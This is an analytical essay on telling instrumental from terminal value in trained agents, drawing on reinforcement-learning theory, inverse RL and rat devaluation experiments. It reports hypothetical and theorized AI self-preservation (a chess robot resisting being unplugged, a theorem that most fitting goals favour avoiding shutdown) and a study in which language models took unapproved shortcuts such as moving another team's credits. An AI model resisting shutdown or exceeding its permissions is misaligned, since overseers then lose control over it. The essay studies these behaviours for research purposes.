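# Can any test tell an instrumental value that always paid off in training from a terminal value?

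## The question and the two hypotheses to be told apart

An agent can want a thing for what it leads to or for itself. A shopper, for example, wants money for what it buys, while a miser wants it for its own sake. Philosophers say that money has instrumental value for the shopper and terminal value (also called final or intrinsic value) for the miser. This old distinction in ethics now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because developers train agents by rewarding success. An agent that had to collect keys, money or information on the way to every success may have come to value them instrumentally or terminally. The two kinds of agent behave alike as long as collecting these things leads to success, and differ once it no longer does.

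### Reward, value and policy

For artificial agents, the question arises mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The *reward function* determines this number from what happens at that step. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and is now usually a trained neural network. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward over the long run.

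A *value function* estimates the total reward still to come from a situation. Suppose a chess program receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Capturing the opponent's queen brings no reward, but the position after the capture has a high value because wins tend to follow. Choosing by value lets an agent accept a loss now for a gain later. An agent that cares only about winning will therefore put a high value on being a queen up, so a high value on a means is not by itself evidence that the agent wants it for its own sake.

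The *training distribution* is the range of situations an agent met during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this range matters with a mouse in a maze. The mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. After training, the cheese may be anywhere, and a mouse that learned to seek the corner navigates competently to the wrong place.

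### Wanting a thing for its own sake

A thing has *instrumental value* to an agent if the agent values it only because of what it leads to, and *terminal value* if the agent values it apart from anything it leads to. The *means* is the thing sought, such as a key, and the *end* is the further thing it is useful for, such as an opened chest. The *payoff link* is the fact about the environment that having the means helps to get the end, in this case that keys open chests.

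In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that has seen only this choice cannot tell which is true, but it needs to know because it should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

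One way to tell an end from a means is to keep asking what a thing is good for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a more direct test, which is to imagine the thing existing entirely alone and ask whether it would still be good.

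Moore was asking what is good, mainly in a moral sense. The question about an agent is narrower, since money can have terminal value for a miser without being good in Moore's sense. His procedure still applies: we remove whatever the means leads to and see whether the agent still values the means. An agent may value something both for itself and for its usefulness, as with a person who exercises for health and also enjoys it.

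The labels are easy to misapply. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent whose users want it to shut down, but whose reward function mistakenly gives reward for each step towards shutdown. The agent then has a motive to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but on the definitions above it is still a means, because the agent stays on for the sake of the reward.

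### Means that serve almost any end

Some means are useful for so many goals that we can expect agents to seek them even if we don't know the agents' goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes such drives in AI systems, including self-protection and acquiring resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to win games of chess. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It needs computing power to run its search, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. The robot values these things only because they help it win at chess.

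The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Continued operation is one, because an agent can usually do more to advance its future plans if it is still running. Resources are another, because nearly any project can use matter, energy and computing power. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use surplus resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

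Information serves an end by improving decisions. In formal models, its worth is the expected result of the best decisions made with it minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. Information that will never change a decision is therefore worth zero, unless, as Bostrom notes, the agent also values knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal for which information stops being useful. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

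The thesis has some mathematical support. Suppose an observer knows nothing about an agent's goal and treats the reward of each possible outcome as a random draw between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets an expected reward of 1/2, while an agent that can pick the better of two gets 2/3. Extra options therefore increase the expected reward, averaged over possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorem covers optimal policies, and the paper leaves the extension to trained policies for later work.

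Researchers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts its core but proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power until we know something about its final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that a thing would be useful for many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things as well. This distinction seems right, but even if an agent finds money useful and pursues it, the thesis gives no reason to think that the agent wants money for its own sake.

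Training could lead an agent to value a means for its own sake. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes a heuristic that a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes together with reward. Many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. This argument is about what may happen, and no experiment on resources specifically supports it. But it shows why the most widely useful means are also the hardest to interpret. The more tasks reward an agent for seeking them, the less we can infer from its training record about why it seeks them.

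Counting what agents do in realistic work does not remove the ambiguity. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven office-like tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut, such as moving cloud credits out of another team's budget without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. One would expect such a rise if the models took the shortcut to complete the task, but it does not rule out that they also valued the credits themselves. The researchers use their label only for the action they observed, without attributing it to a particular cause.

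### Two agents and a token

A small invented example lets us state the two hypotheses exactly. In each round, an agent finds one token, which it can leave or pick up. If it picks up the token, it can trade it for a prize, and in training the trade always works. The round then ends. The trainer's reward function subtracts 2 for picking up the token and adds 10 for getting the prize. Nothing else affects the reward.

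Agent I (for instrumental) values only the prize and takes the cost into account. Agent T (for terminal) weighs the prize and the cost exactly as agent I does, but also places an intrinsic value *w* on picking up a token. The trainer's reward does not include *w*.

| Course of action | Worth to agent I | Worth to agent T | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick it up and keep it | −2 | *w* − 2 | −2 |
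| Pick it up and trade it | 8 | 8 + *w* | 8 |

For both agents, trading a token is worth 10 more than keeping it. For agent I, picking one up to trade is worth 8 more than leaving it; for agent T, it is worth 8 + *w* more. So for any *w* of zero or more, both agents pick up and trade the token in every round, and both earn 8 each time. Reward cannot favour either agent, because it depends only on what they do. Their training records would be identical even if *w* were 1,000, and more rounds would not separate them. Researchers call this underspecification, where many different trained models do equally well in training but behave differently outside it.

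The result depends on the worth *w* coming from picking up a token, not from holding it. If *w* came from holding the token, an agent T with a *w* above 10 would refuse to trade, and its low reward would identify it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this kind of round. They call one setting of an environment a level, and they compare the goal the designers intend with a proxy goal that the agent might have learned instead. A level is non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. If we treat agent T's values as the proxy, every training round of the token task is non-distinguishing. They point out that such levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

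### Three meanings of "do they differ?"

The question of whether agents I and T differ can be about their choices on the training tasks, the choices they would make in situations that never occurred in training, or the mechanisms that produce their choices. By construction, they make the same choices on the training tasks, so analyzing the training record more closely can't tell them apart. The evidence has to come from new situations or from inside the agent.

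A new situation can distinguish the agents only if it changes the relation between means and end. Changing the token's colour leaves the payoff link intact, so both agents behave as before. If the trade stopped working, agent I would leave the token, while agent T would still take it whenever *w* exceeded the loss from taking it. A change in supply can also disturb the relation enough to separate them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in a maze game, *Keys and Chests*, where chests outnumbered keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them could open nothing. Thorstad objects that examples like this one come from very simple systems.

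The situation may also differ only in that the agent can stay at the means. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that spends most of its time in a waiting state with no reward. With illustrative numbers, each attempt to leave that state succeeds one time in a hundred. The agent then passes through the means, where the reward is −1, reaches the end, where the reward is 20, and returns to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, about 0.19 per step. If the agent also values the means itself at 2, each step there counts as +1. The cycle then yields 21, about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means yields 1 per step, so an agent maximising this total stays there for good. Under the original reward it gets −1 per step, the worst result available.

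The analysis concerns a reward function that mistakenly rewards the means, but an agent with a *w* of its own would act the same way. Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the route to a key includes a ladder. A trained agent's learned reward function gave reward for getting close to the key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The token task offers only one token per round, so an agent has no such opportunity, and a worth that would wreck behaviour elsewhere has no visible effect.

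The question about machinery is separate, because two agents could make the same choices everywhere but reach them differently. One might work out each time that the token leads to the prize, while the other might follow a stored rule that happens to cover every case. This difference is comparatively easy to locate in some designs, such as the PlaNet agent, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses as an illustration. PlaNet chooses its actions with separate learned models. A transition model predicts the result of a sequence of actions, and a reward model scores that result. In such an agent, *w* would be an extra score that the reward model gives for picking up a token. Developers who fit the reward model to the reward recorded at each step could detect *w* as a prediction error, even though the agent's choices earned full reward. A single-network policy has no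 such labelled part. Any goals, predictions and plans are implicit in its weights and activations, and an investigator has to find them before asking which of them assigns value to the token.

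## Check what the training record leaves open

Agents I and T have identical training records because in every round of the token task, a token cost 2 and bought a prize. Real training tasks usually vary more. In some of them, the means may have been useless or worth less than the reward given up to get it, and an agent with a large *w* would have lost reward there. An investigator should look for such tasks before designing a new test, because they may already limit how large *w* can be.

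### Equal scores from different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much underspecified models can differ. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. The copies classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

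They then ran a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to expose a property that the ordinary test does not measure. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its value on ordinary photographs. The lower average could just mean that pixelated pictures are harder, but the wider spread is the sign of underspecification, because copies that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs handled pixelation differently. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

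More data of the same kind may not help, as a simple epidemic model shows. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with recovery in ten days gives growth of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day, and a transmission rate of 0.4 with recovery in five days gives 0.4 − 0.2, which is also 0.2. Early case counts therefore can't distinguish the two. When D'Amour and colleagues simulated such an epidemic, pairs of transmission and recovery rates that fitted the early cases identically led to predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The token task has the same structure, since the agent's choice to pick up and trade depends only on whether 8 + *w* is positive.

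Reinforcement learning agents show the same effect. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, again varying only the seed. They then replaced the yellow line with a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated well. This is probably because digital images encode yellow as red plus green, so an agent can learn to find the line through either colour channel for the same reward.

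The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Exactly one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. An investigator therefore has to test the specific agent, because a result for one trained network may not hold for a copy retrained with another seed. Checking a few copies would probably miss a trait that appears once in 512.

### The goals that fit the record

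*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a corresponding set for goals, the *training-compatible goal set*. It contains every reward function under which the trained agent chooses the best available action in each state it visited in training.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level, the set contains both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. In the token task, the set contains agent T with any *w* down to −8. An agent with a *w* of −5 dislikes picking up tokens but still does so in every round, because the trade leaves it 3 better off. The training record is therefore compatible with an agent that loves tokens, is indifferent to them, or moderately dislikes them.

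Goals in the set can assign any reward to states that the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to prove a result about shutdown. Suppose the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and nothing that lies ahead occurred in training. If a goal in the set favours shutting down, we can swap its reward for being shut down with its reward for another state that the agent could visit repeatedly. The swap does not affect training, so the new goal is also in the set. But the new goal favours carrying on, because the agent can now collect the larger reward many times. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favour carrying on, which is 90% for nine states. The proof requires an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards.

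Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the result is analytic, not experimental. The result replaces an idealized optimal agent with an idealized agent whose goal fits its training.

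Evidence from trained networks counts against a uniform draw. If the cheese is always in one corner during training, then for every square of a new maze, the set includes a goal that would send the mouse there, so random draws would send different mice to different places. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner consistently across seeds. The shutdown theorem could still apply without predicting which goal an agent will learn, since most goals in the set favour carrying on, but only if training does not favour an unusual minority of the set.

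The set therefore lists the hypotheses that a test has to separate, but counting them does not show how likely each one is. The values of *w* that fit the token task run from −8 upwards without limit. Most of that range is positive, but it doesn't follow that *w* probably is.

Which goal an agent learns depends on its training method's inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* predicts that learned proxies will tend to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. Many means fit this description. For example, an agent finds a key before it opens a chest, and may find many keys for each chest it opens. This is a reason to suspect that agents learn to value means terminally, but it doesn't tell us how strong the effect is in any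 given agent.

### What to look for in the training tasks

For each kind of training task, the investigator works out what an agent would do with and without a terminal value for the means. The useful tasks are those where the two answers differ. In most of them, the means was useless, pursuing it would lose the agent more than it could gain, or there was more of it than the agent could use. The table gives an example of each, using the token task.

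| Training round | Agent I | Agent T | What it shows if the agent leaves the unprofitable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade is visibly closed, and a token costs 2 | Leaves it | Takes it if *w* > 2 | *w* is at most 2 |
| The trade is open, but a token costs 13 | Leaves it | Takes it if *w* > 3 | *w* is at most 3 |
| A second token costs 2, but there is only one prize | Takes one | Takes both if *w* > 2 | *w* is at most 2 |

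Each refusal sets an upper limit on *w*, and the refusal that saved the agent the least sets the lowest limit. An agent that leaves a useless token costing 0.1 has a *w* of at most 0.1. Free surplus tokens are less informative. Leaving one suggests that *w* is not positive, but taking one doesn't prove that *w* is positive, because agent I has no reason to refuse it. Training on free surplus tokens also doesn't penalize an agent for valuing them.

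When people say that training "always rewarded" an agent for seeking a means, they usually mean that seeking it increased reward in the tasks the agent met, and seldom that it would have done so however much the agent had to give up. If the keys in a maze lay at varying distances, a detour to some of them probably lost more reward than a chest provided, so an agent that insisted on every key would have received less reward overall. The investigator should therefore check what the agent had to give up for the means in each task and whether it ever declined to do so. If the agent never had a reason to decline, the record sets no upper limit on *w*. In *Keys and Chests*, for instance, the training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was never wasteful.

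The agent must also have been able to tell beforehand that the means was useless. Suppose 30% of trades fail at random. Agent I expects to earn 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 from picking up a token, so it keeps picking them up. The logs would then contain many tokens that bought nothing, but they would not limit *w*, because both agents would have picked up every one.

### How many exceptions are enough

A few exceptions can make a large difference. In the CoinRun experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

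They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Even a 2% share made agents run past the coin much less often in the test levels, and larger shares helped further. Since an agent may hit a coin by accident, the researchers also measured how often agents touched an invisible coin, as a baseline for complete indifference.

The 2% figure applies to one game and is not a general threshold. The same researchers trained other agents in mazes where the cheese appeared at random within a region around the upper right corner. The corner was then an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Missing the coin in CoinRun forfeits the whole reward for the level, whereas an agent that goes to the corner of such a maze may still end up close to the cheese. This may partly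 explain why the results differ, though the experiments do not isolate its effect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training may fail to correct an agent that pursues a proxy goal if few levels penalise that goal. Training usually stops at a policy that is close to optimal. Suppose that total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and that training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the share of levels that penalise the proxy goal is no larger than ε, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal on every level. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often it will happen.

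In the token task, suppose the trade is visibly closed in 2% of rounds. An agent T with a *w* above 2 still picks up the token in these rounds and loses 2 each time, which averages 0.04 per round. The best possible average is 7.84, so the shortfall is about half a percent. If the trade is closed in only one round in a thousand, the shortfall is about 0.025%. A developer could easily accept either agent as fully trained. The audit should therefore multiply the share of exceptional tasks by the reward that an agent with the terminal value would have lost on them, and compare the result with the trained agent's actual shortfall.

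How the developers chose the training tasks also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary random sampling with methods that look for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward falls far short of the best achievable. These methods can make a rare kind of level common in training for as long as the agent keeps failing on it. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained this way were more robust to goal misgeneralization, although they sometimes still pursued the proxy. These methods can only choose among levels the developers have made available. If the game has no setting that closes the trade, the agent will never encounter a useless token in training.

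### What behaviour can reveal about rewards

If the audit finds no informative task, the investigator needs new ones. But some differences between reward functions don't affect behaviour in any task, so there is no point testing for them. Researchers studying *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, have identified these differences.

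Ng and Russell gave the basic condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that we know the agent's policy and how its actions change the state of the environment. Let *R* list the reward for each state. Let *P* be the table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, and let *Pₐ* be the same table for an agent that takes action *a* instead. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its worth that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The policy is optimal for *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

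(*P* − *Pₐ*)(1 − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The expression (1 − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* gives the value of each state if the agent follows its policy from there on. The inequality therefore means that taking some other action for one step never leads, on average, to states of higher value. It has to hold in every state. Many lists *R* usually satisfy it, and one of them is always the list of zeros, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer any other policy.

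Observing more than the agent's best actions doesn't solve the problem. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider an agent that takes every action with some probability and better actions more often, so an observer can see how strongly it prefers one action to another. They prove that for any such policy and any value function, exactly one reward function produces both.

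The policy doesn't fix how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the value of the state it leads to, because there are more rewards to find than independent numbers in the policy. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 rewards, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. That leaves ten numbers free, which are the values of the ten states. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning, and separating a token's terminal value from its instrumental value is a case of the same problem.

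They also show that an observer can recover a reward function up to an added constant if the same function guides behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to agents that differ in both environment and discount factor, and gives conditions for recovering the reward function from two agents and from three.

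Delaying the prize can also tell the two agents apart in the token task. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the prize arrives 16 steps after the pickup. At the time of the pickup, the prize is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁶, or about 1.85. Agent I leaves the token because this is less than the 2 it gives up to take it. An agent T with a *w* of 3 still takes the token, because it gets that terminal value immediately. The test leaves the payoff link intact, but it works only on an agent that discounts the future.

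### Which ambiguities an experiment can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they cannot. Two reward functions are *behaviourally equivalent* if they make the same policies optimal in every possible environment. Adding the same constant to every state's reward gives an equivalent function. So does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, just as counting in cents instead of dollars changes no decision. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity between equivalent functions *representational unidentifiability*. They also include the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything, since such an agent could act in any way.

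An agent that values the prize at 10, the cost at 2 and the pickup at 3 makes the same choices as one that values them at 100, 20 and 30, so we can infer *w* from behaviour only relative to something else, such as the prize. The added constant doesn't change the agent's choices in Amin and Singh's setting, where the process never ends. But if an agent can end an episode early, a bonus for every step gives it a reason to keep going.

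*Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity that remains because the observer has not seen the agent in the right environments. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square *x*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, but less. In the original maze, it would take the same route either way. If the experimenter adds walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* only 4, an agent that values *y* enough goes there instead.

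An experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely can remove all of this ambiguity for rewards that depend only on the state. Amin and Singh give a procedure in two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The experimenter arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state for good or move to the other one. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates.
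2. Measure every other state against these two. In each state, the agent can stay where it is or accept a gamble between the best and the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. If it is indifferent at a 30% chance of the best state, that state lies 30% of the way from the worst to the best.

The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of one hundredth of the range, about twenty environments are enough. The experiments recover the agent's reward function up to scale and an added constant. The first stage resembles Moore's test of imagining a thing in isolation. If an agent can hold a token forever but has nothing to buy with it, its choice shows whether it prefers having the token to not having it.

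These guarantees assume that the agent acts optimally in each environment and that the observer sees its whole policy. Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic case, in which the experimenter could only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

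Experimenters can learn more by choosing each new environment based on earlier results. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) studied an agent that walks to the nearest of three goal squares. In a fixed maze it keeps visiting the same goal, so repeated runs cannot reveal the other two. Their method picks mazes in which the current estimate of the reward function is likely to perform badly, and it located all three goals within three rounds.

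Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, accept that many reward functions will fit the demonstrations and propose a criterion for choosing one policy to use in a new setting. That is reasonable for someone who has to deploy a policy now, but it does not help to decide between agents I and T, because the chosen policy is a compromise between the two hypotheses.

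### A worth that changes nothing

Amin and Singh's result covers rewards that depend only on the state. Rewards can also depend on the transition, meaning the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. Picking up a token and spending one are both transitions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what behaviour leaves undetermined about such rewards.

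One source of ambiguity is the odds of different outcomes. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. If we raise the reward for one by 5 and lower the reward for the other by 5, the action is worth the same on average and the agent behaves as before. In a new environment where the action always leads to the outcome with the raised reward, the action is worth 5 more than it was before the change. An outcome that was impossible in training can have any reward. If every trade succeeded, for instance, the record does not constrain how the agent values a failed one. A new environment with different odds can expose these differences.

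*Potential shaping* is an ambiguity that survives every change of environment. It replaces a reward function *R* with

*R′* = *R* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where *s* is the state that the agent leaves, *s′* is the state it reaches, and Φ is a function, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives the potential of the state it enters, reduced by one step's discount, and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment, as Cao and colleagues recount.

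With γ = 1, the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states *s₀*, *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are Φ(*s₁*) − Φ(*s₀*), then Φ(*s₂*) − Φ(*s₁*), and so on. Every potential except the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is Φ(end) − Φ(*s₀*). Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero at terminal states, which leaves −Φ(*s₀*). This depends only on where the episode starts, so the agent cannot affect it. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the best one remains the best. The same cancellation works for γ below 1, since the formula discounts the potential at the same rate as the reward.

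In the token task, let Φ be *w* while the agent holds a token and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the agent receives a reward of *w* when it picks up the token and a penalty of *w* when it spends the token, loses it or reaches the end of the round. With γ below 1, it also receives a penalty for each step of holding. At γ = 0.9 and *w* = 10, the reward is 9 at pickup, and the penalties are 1 for each step of holding and 10 when the agent gives up the token. These rewards and penalties add up to zero once each is discounted for its delay.

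The repayment at the end of the round is essential. If the agent had to repay *w* only when it spent the token, it would in effect receive *w* for holding the token, and an agent with a *w* above 10 would again refuse to trade. A small difference in how an episode ends can turn a harmless worth into one that changes behaviour.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason to regard a repaid worth as bookkeeping. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. Wiewiora proves that an agent receiving potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives no extra reward but starts with suitably adjusted Q-values. For a broad class of policies, the two also behave identically. The extra reward for a token therefore has the same effect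 as an initial guess that tokens lead to something good.

### Three forms of terminal value

A terminal value for tokens can take at least three forms. A *repaid worth* is the loan just described. A *pickup worth* is an amount *w* that the agent gains at pickup and keeps, as in agent T. A *holding worth* is an amount *h* that the agent gains for every step it holds the token. The table shows the total for each course of action with γ = 1, in a round where the agent could hold the token for *n* steps.

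| Course of action | No terminal value | Repaid worth | Pickup worth | Holding worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick it up and keep it | −2 | −2 | *w* − 2 | *nh* − 2 |
| Pick it up and trade it at once | 8 | 8 | 8 + *w* | 8 |

The column for a value that always paid off is the same as the column for no terminal value. It would stay the same if the trade closed, the cost rose or the number of tokens grew.

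A pickup worth leads the agent to collect tokens it can't use, as long as *w* is greater than what it loses by picking one up. It doesn't make the agent reluctant to spend tokens, because spending doesn't take away the worth it has already received. If the agent can put a token down and pick it up again, it may repeat this indefinitely. An investigator who looks only for hoarding could therefore miss a strong pickup worth in an agent that spends freely.

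A holding worth makes the agent reluctant to spend. If the agent must trade at once or not at all, it keeps the token whenever *nh* is greater than 10. With an *h* of 0.5 and 10 steps left, holding would bring only 5, so the agent trades. With 30 steps left, holding would bring 15, so it keeps the token. Training in short rounds can therefore hide a holding worth that would dominate the agent's behaviour in longer ones. If the trade stays open, the agent waits until the last moment and then trades, collecting both the holding worth and the prize. Waiting loses no reward unless the task penalises delay, so unexplained delays before spending are worth checking for even when the agent earned full reward.

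Behavioural tests can therefore detect a pickup worth or a holding worth, but not a repaid worth. A claim that an agent has a repaid worth can only be about the agent's internal accounting. For the other two, the price of the means determines the smallest worth a test can detect. An agent with a pickup worth of 1 leaves a useless token that costs 2, just as agent I does, but picks up one that costs 0.5.

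## Learn the procedure from animal experiments: make the end worthless and watch

An investigator can separate agents I and T by raising the price of a token or by closing the trade. Psychologists who study animals more often use *outcome devaluation*, in which they train an animal to work for food, make the food worthless to it, and watch whether it keeps working. In the token task, this would mean cutting the prize's worth from 10 to 0, which would separate the two agents just as closing the trade does. An animal's behavior is harder to interpret, because it can also keep working out of habit, without valuing either the food or the work.

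### How Adams and Dickinson ran the test

Adams and Dickinson published the first experiment of this kind in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe it in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. It had three stages:

1. Training. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Devaluation. Away from the lever, the rats ate pellets and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Over several pairings they came to eat fewer pellets. A control group also had pellets and injections, but not together.
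3. Test. The rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control rats.

The devaluation takes place away from the lever so that illness never follows a press. Otherwise the rats might learn to avoid the lever, and a drop in pressing would not show that they had been pressing for the pellets.

A rat might press less after the injection because it still feels unwell or because it has gone for days without practice. The control group accounts for both possibilities. In the standard design, which Bouton (2021) sets out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the control rats get the same food and drug as the experimental rats, but the food and the drug come on separate days, so the control rats have no reason to connect the food with the illness.

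The unrewarded test matters most. If the lever still delivered pellets, even a rat with no idea what pressing was for could learn to press less, because each press would bring it something it now disliked. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in a row for sucrose, then made the sucrose repellent. In an unrewarded test, these rats performed the earlier action as often as the control group did. When the actions delivered sucrose again, the rats started at about the control group's rate but soon cut back on both actions.

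Any animal works less once the food stops coming, which is a drawback of an unrewarded test. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior during Acquisition and Devaluation Procedures in Mice* reports that in mice this decline dominated the results of devaluation tests. This is a reason to keep the test short and compare groups instead of waiting for the pressing to stop.

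When pressing falls by more than it does in the control group, the animal must know that the action produces the food and must judge the food by its present needs, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they had to combine their knowledge that pressing produced pellets with their new dislike of them. Psychologists call such behaviour *goal-directed*. In the terms we used for agents, pressing the lever had instrumental value for these rats.

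Devaluing the food often reduces lever pressing without ending it. Researchers have taken the remaining presses as evidence of habit, but Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, caution that the animal may be pressing to find out whether food will come again, and that in most experiments the food keeps some of its worth. For the same reasons, we can't take the remaining presses as a measure of terminal value.

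### Breaking the payoff link

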